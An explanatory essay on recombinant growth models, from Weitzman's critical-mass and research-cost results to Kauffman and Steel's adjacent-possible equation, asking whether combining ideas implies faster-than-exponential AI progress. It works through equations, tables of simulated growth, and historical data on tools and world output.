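# Recombinant growth and AI progress: does combining ideas lead to faster-than-exponential growth, and what happens when old ideas become obsolete?

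## What it means to say that ideas grow by recombination

Recombinant growth is a theory in economics that people make new ideas by combining existing ones. Each successful new idea can then be combined with others, so a larger stock of ideas yields more new ideas. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the theory its mathematical form in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which compares invention to an agricultural station breeding new plant varieties by crossing old ones. Economists have used the theory mainly to think about the growth of whole economies. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where researchers build new methods largely from older ones and people disagree about whether the pace of progress will stay steady or speed up.

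Weitzman's own example is Thomas Edison's search for a filament, the thin thread in a light bulb that glows when current passes through it. Edison tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before one worked, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation. Nautilus (2026) reports that he had wanted to use tungsten, but nobody could yet make tungsten filaments, and he ended up testing carbonised plant matter. People can therefore think of a combination before they are able to make it. The idea of a carbon filament was also not entirely new. Works in Progress recounts that the British chemist Joseph Swan disputed Edison's patent, saying he had tried a carbonised filament in an evacuated bulb fifteen years earlier. Once the bulb worked, inventors could use it as a component in desk lamps and headlights.

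A close parallel in machine learning is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, which a group of mostly Google researchers published in 2017. Its central part is attention, which lets a network weigh how much the other words in a text matter to the word it is processing. Researchers had introduced attention about three years earlier as an addition to an older kind of translation network. The 2017 group dropped the older network and combined attention with residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers, taken from work on image recognition) and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. Other researchers then built the transformer into their own designs, including image generators and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

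### Where the idea comes from

The view that new ideas come from combining old ones predates its use in economics. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1908) described a sleepless night when ideas collided in his head "until pairs interlocked", and by morning he had established the existence of a new class of functions. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, he argued that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that there are infinitely many and most are of no interest, so the skill lies in choosing among them. He suspected that the useless combinations never reach the inventor's conscious mind.

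The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter put combination at the centre of economic change in *The Theory Of Economic Development*. He described production as combining materials and forces, and development as combining them in new ways that a series of small adjustments could never have reached. His example was the railway, which no number of extra mail coaches would have produced. His "new combinations" include opening a new market or setting up a monopoly, as well as inventions. But his definition lacks the feedback that recombinant growth depends on, in which new combinations become more frequent as old ones accumulate. Schumpeter assumed that new combinations draw their labour and materials from existing businesses, and he noted that under competition they eliminate the old combinations, which is an early form of the problem of obsolescence.

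In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Paul Romer, an economist known for his work on ideas and growth, imagines chemists mixing four elements out of about a hundred, in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10. He counts some 330 billion recipes, which would take the world's laboratories nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. His count includes every mixture 24 times, because it treats each ordering of the same four elements as a new choice. The corrected total is about 13.5 billion mixtures, which would still take some 37,000 years to test. One four-element mixture, of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen, turned out to be a superconductor at temperatures far higher than anyone had thought possible.

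Romer's hundred elements are a fixed list, but Weitzman let the list grow by adding each successful combination to it. He also concluded that growth is limited less by finding potential ideas than by developing them into usable form. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, credits Romer and Weitzman with the insight that new ideas are often combinations, and says it is largely absent from state-of-the-art growth models.

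W. Brian Arthur, of the Santa Fe Institute, took a similar view of technology. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, he points out that the jet engine did not come from steady changes to the piston engine. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, he follows the triode, an early vacuum tube, through about four decades. The triode was a building block of radio, and in a slightly different circuit it worked as a switch. Engineers wired these switches into logic circuits, and logic circuits into early computers. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak imitated the process with simulated logic circuits, building complicated ones out of simpler ones that already existed.

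Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, adds two qualifications that affect the mathematics. Some building blocks come from newly discovered natural phenomena rather than from older technologies. Also, most new technologies never become building blocks for anything else, so the stock available for further invention is smaller than the total number of inventions.

*The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) tests a model of this kind on historical data from three domains and concludes that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. In its example, GPS satellite navigation needs only three components if earlier combinations count as ready-made parts, and at least thirteen if they do not. Yet *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes empirical support for the recombination view as limited and in many cases inconclusive, although the mathematics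 is well developed. It is fairly easy to show that inventions contain earlier inventions, but the whole argument about acceleration depends on the further claim that a larger stock of ideas makes new ones arrive faster.

### The growth equation

Let N be the stock of ideas, meaning the number of ideas available for combining at a given time. One equation covers the main possibilities:

dN/dt = a · N^(1+z)

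The left side is the number of new ideas per year. The constant a sets the pace, and z measures how strongly the stock feeds back on its own growth. Dividing both sides by N gives the percentage growth rate, a · N^z. The kinds of growth differ in how that rate changes.

With z = −1 the stock drops out of the right side. The same number of ideas arrives every year and growth is linear. With z = 0 the percentage rate is constant, which is exponential growth: N = N₀ · e^(at), where N₀ is the starting stock, and the doubling time never changes. With z above 0 the percentage rate itself rises as ideas accumulate, so each doubling takes less time than the last. That is super-exponential growth, and its solution is

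N(t) = N₀ / (1 − a · z · N₀^z · t)^(1/z)

The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(a · z · N₀^z), when N becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

When z = 1, every pair of ideas can combine. A stock of N ideas contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to N²/2 once N is large. If a fixed share of those pairs yields something new each year, the flow of new ideas rises with the square of the stock, and the stock becomes infinite at time 1/(a · N₀). Endless doublings fit into a finite time because each takes half as long as the one before, and a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one.

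In the table, every column starts with 100 ideas and a growth rate of 5% a year.

| Years | Linear (z = −1) | Exponential (z = 0) | z = 0.5 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 128 | 131 | 133 |
| 10 | 150 | 165 | 178 | 200 |
| 15 | 175 | 212 | 256 | 400 |
| 19 | 195 | 259 | 363 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 272 | 400 | infinite |
| 39 | 295 | 703 | 160,000 | no value |
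| 40 | 300 | 739 | infinite | no value |

After five years, the exponential and z = 1 columns differ by about 4%. With noisy data, nobody could tell from those years alone which curve growth was following.

When ideas grow by recombination, the value of z depends on how many combinations people try. In a simulation in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), the number of combinations at each step could not exceed half the number of ideas, and a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The stock grew by a constant rate of about 12% per step, so recombination alone produced exponential growth (z = 0). If attempts keep up with the number of pairs, z is 1, and if people could try every set of three, z would be 2. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write that if the number of combinations were the only limit on new knowledge, Weitzman's model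 would give "unrealistic super-exponential growth"; in the full model, research also requires resources.

### Why the infinite date is not a forecast

No stock of ideas can be infinite, so the equation has to fail somewhere before its singularity. The doubling times in the table's last column suggest where. At 2,000 ideas the next doubling takes six months, but at ten million it takes less than an hour, which is hardly enough time to run an experiment, let alone learn of ten million new results and start combining them. The equation omits the time and cost of experiments, which is harmless only while the stock is small.

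Recombination produces a singularity only if the time needed for a generation of ideas can shrink to zero. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which each round takes a fixed time, however many ideas there are. It begins with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and supposes that 1% of pairs are viable. Testing them all gives 49 new ideas. The next round tests only the untried pairs, and the stock reaches 210. The same rule then gives 319, 607, 1,939, 18,889 and about 1.8 million. This growth is super-exponential, since each round soon roughly squares the stock and divides it by 200. But the stock is still finite at any given time, because only a finite number of rounds can have taken place.

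Counting each pair once also introduces a threshold, which the smooth equation lacks. If the same procedure starts with 40 ideas, growth stops at about 55 because each round brings too few new pairs to sustain the next. With z = 1, the smooth equation explodes from any starting stock, and a smaller stock only delays the explosion.

World population is a real example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve very close to z = 1 to estimates of population over two thousand years. The curve matched the past well and reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow around 1970, though, and in the mid-2020s the world had only a little over eight billion people. A good fit to super-exponential growth can be evidence that a feedback has been operating, but it is very little help in predicting how long the feedback will last.

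### Possible combinations, useful ideas and capability

Much of the confusion about recombination comes from sliding between three quantities that can grow at very different speeds.

The number of possible combinations follows by arithmetic from the number of existing ideas, and it is enormous. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ideas. If combinations can be of any size, each extra idea doubles their number. In the essay's example, 266 ideas already allow about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This number can rise without anyone doing any research, so it doesn't measure how fast anyone is making progress.

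The number of useful ideas depends on what people test and how much of it works. The example above assumes that 1% of pairs work, so 4,950 possible pairs yield 49 useful ideas. It also assumes that this share stays constant, but the share might fall as ideas become more elaborate and harder to fit together, or rise as people get better tools for finding promising pairs. N in the growth equation is the number of useful ideas, so the number of possible combinations can't be substituted for it.

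Capability is how well AI systems perform, not how many ideas went into them. In the essay's example, the light bulb was valuable mainly because it gave better light than the candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. Similarly, twenty new variants of a training method may count as twenty new ideas yet barely improve a model, while a single change can improve it a great deal. Developers can also raise capability without new ideas, by spending more on computing power.

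A theory of how the number of ideas grows isn't enough to predict how fast AI will improve, because that also depends on how capability relates to the number of ideas. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of the number of useful ideas, so that each tenfold increase in ideas brings the same improvement. Then a stock of ideas that grows exponentially would give only linear progress, and the near-squaring in the essay's example would give progress that is eventually exponential, but no faster.

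Two questions remain. The first is whether recombination gives good reason to expect AI capability to grow faster than exponentially after a slow start. The second is whether that expectation still holds if new methods replace old ones, so that the stock of ideas loses some as it gains others.

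## Weitzman's model: ideas are scarce at first, research capacity later

In the equation dN/dt = a · N^(1+z), growth is exponential if z is 0 and faster than exponential if z is 1, but the equation doesn't explain why z would have either value. Weitzman's model offers an explanation in which invention requires both untried pairs of ideas and the money to try them. Growth speeds up while untried pairs are the scarcer ingredient, then settles at a constant percentage rate once money is scarcer.

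### How the model works

Weitzman writes A for the stock of useful ideas, and time passes in separate periods, which can be thought of as years. Researchers have already tried most of the A(A − 1)/2 pairs in earlier periods. The raw material for this year's research is only the new pairs, which Weitzman calls H:

H(t) = A(t)[A(t) − 1]/2 − A(t − 1)[A(t − 1) − 1]/2

If the stock of ideas grows from 100 to 149, the number of pairs rises from 4,950 to 11,026, so H is 6,076. Each of these new pairs includes at least one of the 49 ideas added last year. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, follows Weitzman in calling the new pairs seed ideas, because someone still has to find out which of them will lead to usable ideas.

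Let π be the probability that a pair turns out to be useful. The number of new useful ideas is then

A(t + 1) − A(t) = π · H(t)

Suppose for the moment that π is fixed. A little algebra turns the equation into a relation between one year's new ideas and the last year's:

new ideas this year = new ideas last year × π × [A(t) + A(t − 1) − 1]/2

The bracket divided by two is roughly the average size of the stock over the two years. The number of new ideas each year is therefore the previous year's number times a multiplier that grows with the stock. With π at 1%, the multiplier is 1.24 after the stock grows from 100 to 149, and about 12.7 after it grows from 607 to 1,939. Weitzman proved that such a stock can grow faster than exponentially.

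But π is not fixed in the full model. It depends on how much money researchers spend on each pair. If total research spending is J, then spending per pair is J/H, and

new ideas = H · π(J/H)

Weitzman assumes that π is zero when nobody spends anything, rises with spending per pair but by less with each further dollar, and never exceeds 1. An economy that doubles both its untried pairs and its research budget gets twice as many new ideas. If it doubles only one, it gets less than twice as many.

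A specific curve makes this easier to see. Privileggi uses π(x) = βx/(βx + 1), where x is spending per pair and β measures how efficiently research turns money into ideas. The number of new ideas is then

βJ · H/(βJ + H)

Here H is the number of new ideas there would be with unlimited money, and βJ is the number with unlimited untried pairs. The actual number is always less than both. If the budget makes βJ equal to 100, researchers get about 9 new ideas from 10 untried pairs, 50 from 100 pairs, about 91 from 1,000, and 99.99 from a million. At that point another million pairs would add almost nothing, but doubling the budget would raise the total from about 100 to nearly 200.

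Weitzman assumes that society funds research with a constant share of its output. Output depends on capital (such as machines and buildings) and on the stock of ideas, so more ideas mean more output and a larger research budget. A is the number of ideas, all weighted equally, and the model has no separate measure of their quality.

### The critical mass

In the early stage money is plentiful, so researchers can test every pair once. Suppose again that 1% succeed. The pairs tested so far are then simply all the pairs in the stock, which makes the arithmetic short:

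A(next) = A(start) + 0.01 × A(A − 1)/2

A(start) is the initial number of ideas and A is the current number. The results are averages, so they include fractions of an idea.

Starting from 50 ideas, the stock reaches 62 after one round and 85 after ten, then levels off at 90.5, much as the earlier start from 40 ideas did at about 55. Starting from 51 ideas, the stock keeps growing, but it slows so much that it appears to be levelling off too. It reaches 90 after ten rounds and crosses 100 in the 25th, when it is gaining only about half an idea per round. After fifty rounds it is only at 124, but after sixty it is at 550, and three rounds later it is above 700,000. The start from 100 ideas has no such delay.

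The bottleneck is at 100.5 ideas. At that size, an extra idea can pair with each existing one to form roughly 100 new pairs, of which one succeeds on average. Each new idea therefore leads to fewer than one further idea on average when the stock is below 100.5, and more than one when it is above. An epidemic similarly grows or dies out depending on whether each infected person infects more than one other on average.

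The critical starting stock is only about half of that, 50.5, because a new field begins with a store of untested pairs. Fifty ideas form 1,225 such pairs, which give growth an initial push. For a success rate p, the critical starting stock is (1 + p/2)²/(2p), or about half of 1/p. If 2% of pairs succeed instead of 1%, 26 ideas are enough. If only one in a thousand succeeds, it takes just over 500.

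Real discoveries come in whole numbers, and luck matters a lot when there are few of them. If the calculation rounds down to whole ideas, the run that starts with 51 ideas gets stuck at 91. Two fields with the same number of ideas and the same odds could therefore have very different histories, with one taking off and the other fading out. It would also be hard to predict which would take off, since the runs that start with 50 and 51 ideas are only five ideas apart after ten rounds.

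The stock of ideas can also stop growing because it has used up every combination that its basic ideas allow. This happened in a simulation in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, where the stock followed an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. The ceiling rose steeply with the number of basic ideas. The start from 50 ideas, by contrast, stalls because the success rate is too low for the stock to replenish its supply of untried pairs.

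### Why the acceleration ends

Once a stock of ideas passes the critical mass, it soon contains more pairs than anyone can test. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* supposes that one test costs $1 million. The output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would then pay for 21 million tests a year. Starting from 100 ideas, with one round a year, the sixth round needs about 1.7 million tests, which would cost 8% of that output. The seventh needs 177 million, which would cost more than eight times that output.

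The table shows how a limit on testing affects growth from a starting stock of 100 ideas. The success rate is 1% in every column. In the third column, researchers can carry out at most 60,000 tests a round. In the last column, each idea earns enough to pay for 100 tests a round, so the limit rises with the number of ideas.

| Round | No limit | 60,000 tests a round | 100 tests per idea a round |
|---|---|---|---|
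| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 319 | 319 | 319 |
| 4 | 607 | 607 | 607 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 1,207 | 1,214 |
| 6 | 18,889 | 1,807 | 2,428 |
| 7 | 1.8 million | 2,407 | 4,856 |
| 8 | 16 billion | 3,007 | 9,712 |

All three columns are identical for the first four rounds, because the limits are high enough for researchers to test every untried pair. In the fifth round they have 133,200 untried pairs and can test fewer than half of them. Growth then becomes linear under a fixed limit, at 600 new ideas a round, and exponential under a limit that rises with the stock. In the last column, the growth rate is 41% in the second round, 52% in the third, 90% in the fourth, and 100% in every later round. By the end of the eighth round that column has 47 million pairs, of which researchers have tested fewer than a million. Losing nine-tenths of the untested pairs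 would not affect the next round.

A hard limit on the number of tests is a simplification. In Weitzman's version, researchers work on all the new pairs and spend less and less on each, but the result is the same. Tsur and Zemel explain that if the stock of ideas grows at a steady rate, the number of new pairs grows faster than the stock, while output cannot outgrow the stock for long. Spending per pair therefore shrinks. Suppose ideas, output and the research budget all grow by 2% a year. New pairs then increase by about 4% a year, spending per pair falls by about 2%, and eventually so does the chance that a given pair succeeds. With 4% more pairs and a 2% lower success rate, the number of new ideas grows by about 2%, in step with the budget.

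In Weitzman's model, the success rate per pair of ideas falls forever, even though a dollar of research produces as many new ideas as before. A test of whether good ideas are running out would therefore need to measure whether the cost of each success is rising, because the success rate per attempt can fall even when they are not.

Long-run growth is exponential because, in the model, doubling both capital and ideas doubles output. The number of combinations doesn't affect this result. Once pairs are abundant, the flow of new ideas is proportional to the research budget, which is proportional to output. Output is proportional to the stock of ideas as long as capital keeps pace, so the flow of new ideas is proportional to the stock, which is z = 0 in the growth equation. If doubling capital and ideas more than doubled output, research budgets would grow faster than the stock of ideas and growth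 would accelerate again.

For a standard form of the economy, in which output is θ · K^α · A^(1−α), with K for capital and labour held constant at one unit, the long-run growth rate works out as

g = θ · s_K^α · (s_A · β)^(1−α)

where s_K is the share of output that people invest in capital and s_A the share they spend on research. The constant θ sets the general level of productivity, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. Doubling both shares doubles the growth rate. Neither A(A − 1)/2 nor anything else about combinations appears in the formula. If researchers joined ideas in threes instead of pairs, the economy would reach the money-limited stage at a different time and then grow at exactly the same rate.

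Jones points out that combinatorics plays essentially no formal role in the rate of growth in Weitzman's original model. That may also help explain why economists have used the model so little. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) gives combinations a formal role in a different model, where AI helps search through them.

In Weitzman's model, a shortage of ideas can slow growth at first, but an economy that gets past this shortage never faces it again. Growth then accelerates until ideas are plentiful and research capacity becomes the limit, which it remains from then on. Under this model, we should therefore expect a slow start, followed by a speed-up that ends. Models without research costs have the same slow start, but their speed-up doesn't end.

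### How quickly ideas stop being scarce

Tsur and Zemel rewrote the model in continuous time, which makes it possible to calculate the cost of a new idea for any stock of existing ideas. Each idea added to a stock of A ideas creates A − ½ new pairs. For growth to sustain itself, those pairs must yield one new idea on average, so the success rate must be 1/(A − ½). With 10 ideas, about one in every 9.5 pairs must succeed, which requires a lot of spending per pair. With 1,000 ideas, only about one pair in 1,000 must succeed, so very little spending per pair is enough.

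Privileggi (2013), in *Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, works this out for the curve π(x) = βx/(βx + 1). Setting the success rate equal to 1/(A − ½) gives the spending per pair, and multiplying that by A − ½ pairs gives the expected cost of one new idea:

cost = (1/β) · [1 + 2/(2A − 3)]

With 2 ideas in the stock, a new idea costs 3/β. With 10 it costs about 1.12/β, and with 100 it costs 1.01/β. The cost can never fall below 1/β, its level when pairs are no longer scarce. The flow of new ideas is the research budget divided by this cost, so having more combinations helps only by lowering the cost from 3/β toward 1/β, and most of that fall has happened by the time there are ten ideas.

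On these figures, the scarcity of ideas would hardly matter to any real economy, or to any field of research with a few dozen methods. But the result depends on Privileggi's curve, which generously assumes that any pair of ideas will succeed if researchers spend enough on it. This excludes combinations that can never work, such as the chicken ice cream in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Weitzman's own conditions also allow a curve on which the probability of success levels off well below 1.

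Suppose the curve levels off at 1% instead, with the same slope at the start. The same derivation then gives a cost of

(1/β) · [1 + 1/(0.01 × (A − ½) − 1)]

This cost is infinite at 100.5 ideas, the same threshold as in the round-by-round example, and no amount of money can sustain growth below that. The cost is 201/β at 101 ideas, about 2/β at 200, and about 1.1/β at 1,000. The early bottleneck is now far more serious and lasts for hundreds of ideas instead of a handful, but the cost still settles at 1/β. How long ideas stay scarce therefore depends mostly on what share of combinations could ever work. Nobody has a good estimate of that share for technology in general, and it probably varies widely between fields.

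### Economies that never take off

Weitzman took the share of output that goes to research as given. Tsur and Zemel let society choose the split between consumption, new capital and research that would make people best off over the very long run. In their model, an economy can fail to grow simply because research is not worth its cost.

Whether lasting growth is possible depends on the return on investment once ideas are abundant. In the standard form of the economy above, that return is

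r = θα · [β(1 − α)/α]^(1−α)

The return r has to exceed ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. If it does, ideas, capital, output and consumption can all grow in the long run at the rate (r − ρ)/σ, where σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. For example, if α is ½, θ is 1, β is 0.01, ρ is 3% and σ is 1, the return is 5% and the long-run growth rate is 2%. Society puts 20% of its output into research and another 20% into capital. If β were 0.0036, the return would be only 3%, equal to ρ, and growth would eventually stop, however many untried pairs there were.

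Weitzman's constant research share is reasonable in the long run, but not at the beginning. An economy with little capital and a fair number of ideas should at first spend nothing on research and build up its capital. One with plenty of capital and too few ideas should put all its output into research for a time. Both eventually reach a path where an extra dollar of capital and an extra dollar of research add equally to output.

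Even if the long-run return is high enough, some economies never take off. For each starting stock of ideas, Tsur and Zemel find a threshold of capital above which the economy takes off. Below it, research ends and the economy stagnates with a fixed stock of ideas. In some cases, a stagnating economy first runs down its capital on all-out research, and then research stops abruptly. An observer could mistake that burst of research for the start of a take-off.

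Privileggi developed methods for calculating the threshold and estimated it for one set of parameters. The more ideas an economy began with, the less capital it needed, and beyond a certain number of ideas the threshold vanished. This is because, if an idea is cheap enough, research is profitable even in an economy that has stopped doing it and has a constant stock of ideas, so the economy won't remain in that state.

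With the convenient numbers above, that happens once the cost of an idea falls below about 2.8/β. Under Privileggi's cost formula, this takes just over two ideas, so almost no economy would be trapped. If at most 1% of pairs can ever succeed, it takes about 157 ideas. An economy with 120 ideas would then be past 100.5, the point where each idea begins to have more than one potential successor. It could still stagnate for lack of capital, because each new idea would cost more than it was worth to a poor society.

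Money can also be short at the beginning, which slightly complicates the order of the two bottlenecks. But this early shortage occurs because scarce ideas make each new idea expensive, and it disappears as the stock of ideas grows. Research capacity becomes the limit later, when there are more pairs of ideas than any budget can cover, and further ideas only add to the number of pairs.

### What would make growth halt or become infinite

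A constant growth rate depends on the cost of a new idea settling at a constant level. Weitzman also considered what happens if it doesn't. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, he found that growth can halt if ideas become progressively harder to combine and are important enough to progress. This is presumably because capital then can't make up for the missing ideas. If ideas become easier to combine as they accumulate, growth can become infinite. In some cases in between, it stays exponential.

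Growth depends heavily on how the cost of a new idea changes as the stock of ideas grows. Suppose pairs are already abundant, research budgets grow in proportion to the stock of ideas, A, and the cost of a new idea is proportional to A^c. The flow of new ideas is then proportional to A^(1−c), so z in the growth equation equals −c. If c = 0, the cost is constant and growth is exponential. If c = −½, the cost halves each time the stock quadruples, and growth follows the z = 0.5 column of the earlier table, where the stock becomes infinite after 40 years. If c = ½, the cost doubles each time the stock quadruples. Starting from the same 100 ideas and 5% growth, the stock reaches 400 ideas after 40 years, when the growth rate has dropped to 2.5% and is still falling.

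With c at +½, the stock of ideas keeps growing without limit, and growth "halts" only in the sense that its percentage rate falls towards zero. With c at −½, the research budget still limits how many ideas people get, but each dollar buys more and more of them. Growth can therefore explode in Weitzman's framework even when research is costly, provided that something keeps making research cheaper as ideas accumulate. A large number of combinations can't do that, because once pairs are abundant the cost is already at its floor. The saving would have to come from better ways of choosing or testing pairs.

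A constant cost doesn't fit the record of the last century very well. In the model, constant labour and a constant research share give constant growth. A larger labour force would raise the growth rate, because more people using the same ideas would finance more research. With α at ½, doubling the labour force would raise growth from 2% to 2.8%. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the number of research workers has grown exponentially. Yet growth in US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't account for, fell from an average of 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014.

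Those figures measure an economy's productivity, not the number of useful ideas, so they don't directly show that each idea takes more research to find. Later ideas might take no more research to find but raise productivity less. Either way, a given amount of research seems to have produced less progress over time, and Weitzman's basic model doesn't allow for that.

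## The case that recombination ends in an explosion

In Weitzman's model, growth stops accelerating because testing ideas costs money. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl, the mathematician Mike Steel and several colleagues have built models in which testing is free. In these models, the stock of ideas grows slowly for a long time and then explodes. They argue that human technology has followed this path since the first stone tools. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman remarked in passing that a long slow period followed by an explosion fits the history of innovation quite well.

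The argument starts from what Kauffman calls the adjacent possible, meaning everything people could make next from what they already have. ProSocial World (2025) gives the example of the steam engine, which made locomotives and then trains possible. Hundreds of thousands of years earlier, people could fix an axe head to a handle but could not build a train.

### The equation

Let M be the number of items in existence, whether tools, goods or ideas. The equation of the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) is

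M(next) = M + α₁ · M + α₂ · (number of pairs) + α₃ · (number of triples) + …

and so on, up to the one combination that uses all M items. Each α is the chance that a set of that size yields something new in one period. The chances fall as the sets get larger, because it is harder to make many things work together. The first term covers modifications of a single item, such as a longer knife blade. In this version no item ever drops out of use.

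Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, set the chance for a set of i items at P · α^i. In their worked case α is 0.01 and P is 1, so the chance per period is one in 100 for a single item, one in 10,000 for a pair and one in a million for a triple. Adding up all the sets gives the expected number of new items per period:

P · [(1 + α)^M − 1]

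With 10 items, this is 0.1 new items per period, or about one every ten periods. With 100 items it is 1.7 per period, and with 1,000 items about 21,000.

This flow rises exponentially with the stock, so it eventually outgrows the flow in the growth equation, a · N^(1+z), however large z is.

### Why growth is slow for so long

Each new item multiplies (1 + α)^M by 1.01, so the flow compounds at about 1% per item, as savings compound at a percentage per year. This growth is barely noticeable while a new item arrives only once in ten periods, but once hundreds arrive in every period, the flow multiplies many times over within a single period.

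Steel and colleagues model each arrival as random and prove that, without losses, the stock always becomes infinite in a finite time. The mean time until then is the sum of the mean waits for each successive item, which is 241.7 periods when starting from 10 items. The table applies their formula to each doubling of the stock.

| Items | Mean time to reach them (periods) | Periods until the next doubling | New items that modify a single old one |
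|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 67.4 | 96% |
| 20 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 91% |
| 40 | 128.8 | 52.3 | 82% |
| 80 | 181.0 | 37.7 | 66% |
| 160 | 218.7 | 18.7 | 41% |
| 320 | 237.5 | 4.1 | 14% |
| 640 | 241.6 | 0.2 | 1% |
| infinite | 241.7 | | |

Getting from 10 items to 100 takes 195 periods, about four fifths of the total. The stock grows almost exponentially during that time, by about 1% a period, mainly because people modify single items rather than combine them. Steel and colleagues ran their simulations up to 5,000 items, and on a graph of that scale the early growth looks flat because 80 items take up less than 2% of the height. Once the stock reaches about 126 items, combinations add more new items than modifications do, and the explosion follows within about 35 periods.

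The date of the explosion also depends on chance. Steel and colleagues report a standard deviation of 12.3 periods, but this appears to be a mistake, because their formula gives about 28. The waits for the first ten new items alone have a combined standard deviation of almost 22. However, ten runs of their simulation had a spread of 11.2, which is surprisingly narrow if the true figure is 28. Most of the uncertainty arises before the stock has doubled, when one unusually short or long wait can shift the timing of everything that follows.

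The explosion could be hard to see coming. In the worked case, the doubling time falls from 67 periods to 61 and then 52, a slight warning that would be easy to miss in noisy data. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) study a version with almost no warning. Single items yield modifications at a rate of 1% per period, and every combination, whatever its size, has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new item. The stock grows exponentially until it reaches about 17 items, around period 210, and then explodes. They conclude that the timing is essentially impossible to predict until the explosion is under way. That conclusion depends on assuming that ten items are as easy to combine as two, which makes the number of promising combinations double with every new item.

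If this argument is right, steady exponential growth is not evidence for or against a coming explosion. Because the theory fits both steady and accelerating growth, it needs support from evidence other than the growth curve.

### What the equation leaves out

A hundred items have about 10^30 possible subsets. In the equation, each subset has a chance to succeed in every period, and testing it uses no resources. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but they leave it for future work.

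The equation also gives failed combinations another chance in every period, forever. These endless retries make the explosion inevitable, even starting from a single item. If people tested each combination only once, with the same chances of success as in the worked case, the expected stock would need to start at about 364 items to explode. Starting from 10, it would gain about a tenth of an item and stop.

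Retrying failed combinations is partly realistic. Edison couldn't make a tungsten filament, but later inventors could. However, a combination usually becomes workable because something else has changed, such as a new tool or material. A fixed chance of success per period ignores this and assumes that time alone is enough.

In the original equation, the same set of items can also keep producing new items without limit. Cortês and colleagues correct for this in the extreme case where every combination succeeds. Starting from 2 items, the original equation gives 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38, while the corrected one gives 3, 6, 59 and then 6 × 10^17. Growth is still explosive, so they find the correction uninteresting. It makes little difference in this case because every combination works the first time. When most combinations fail, ruling out repeats brings back the critical mass.

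Finally, nothing in this version becomes obsolete. Steel and colleagues also study versions with losses, and *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) reports that some kinds of ageing rule out a singularity.

### Two million years of tools

The most direct evidence for an explosion would be a count of the items, and Steel and colleagues give a rough one. Our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago and several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnons (50,000 to 15,000 years ago). Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 5,000 years ago, and the world today has billions.

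Suppose these numbers were 12, then 300 as late as 15,000 years ago, then 3,000, then 3 billion. The average doubling time would have been about 560,000 years in the first interval, 3,000 years in the second and 250 years in the third. Such strongly super-exponential growth is the best argument for the theory, because one unchanging process could explain both why people with modern brains had so few tools for so long and why the number then shot up.

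But the equation predicts far too much acceleration. If P and α are set to match the first two intervals, the stock explodes less than a second after it reaches 3,000. A version limited to pairs accelerates much less, but if set to match the rise from 300 to 3,000, it still explodes about 1,100 years later, which would have been almost 4,000 years ago.

The counts are little better than guesses. Wooden tools have rotted away, and "billions" presumably refers to individual products, whereas archaeologists count broad types. A lower figure for today would only widen the gap, though, because growth since Mesopotamia would have been even slower. The number of tools does seem to have grown super-exponentially, but something held it far below what free recombination would give.

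### The Industrial Revolution

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) applies the equation to the Industrial Revolution. World output per person stayed between about $450 and $700 for most of history, in 1990 dollars. It reached about $870 in 1870 and more than $7,600 in 2008. Historians have credited the takeoff to England's political institutions, Calvinism and a new respect for commerce, among other causes. Koppl and colleagues call their explanation "deflationary" because it needs no special cause. They argue that people had been tinkering for hundreds of thousands of years, and that this was bound to lead to a takeoff somewhere. In their account, population growth had previously absorbed the gains and kept incomes low, but the takeoff raised output faster than population could grow.

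To compare this with data, they multiply the number of types of goods by a standard combination of capital and labour:

output = M · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

With suitable constants, the model matches total world output from AD 1 to 2015 reasonably well. A later book, *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023), extends the test to US patents.

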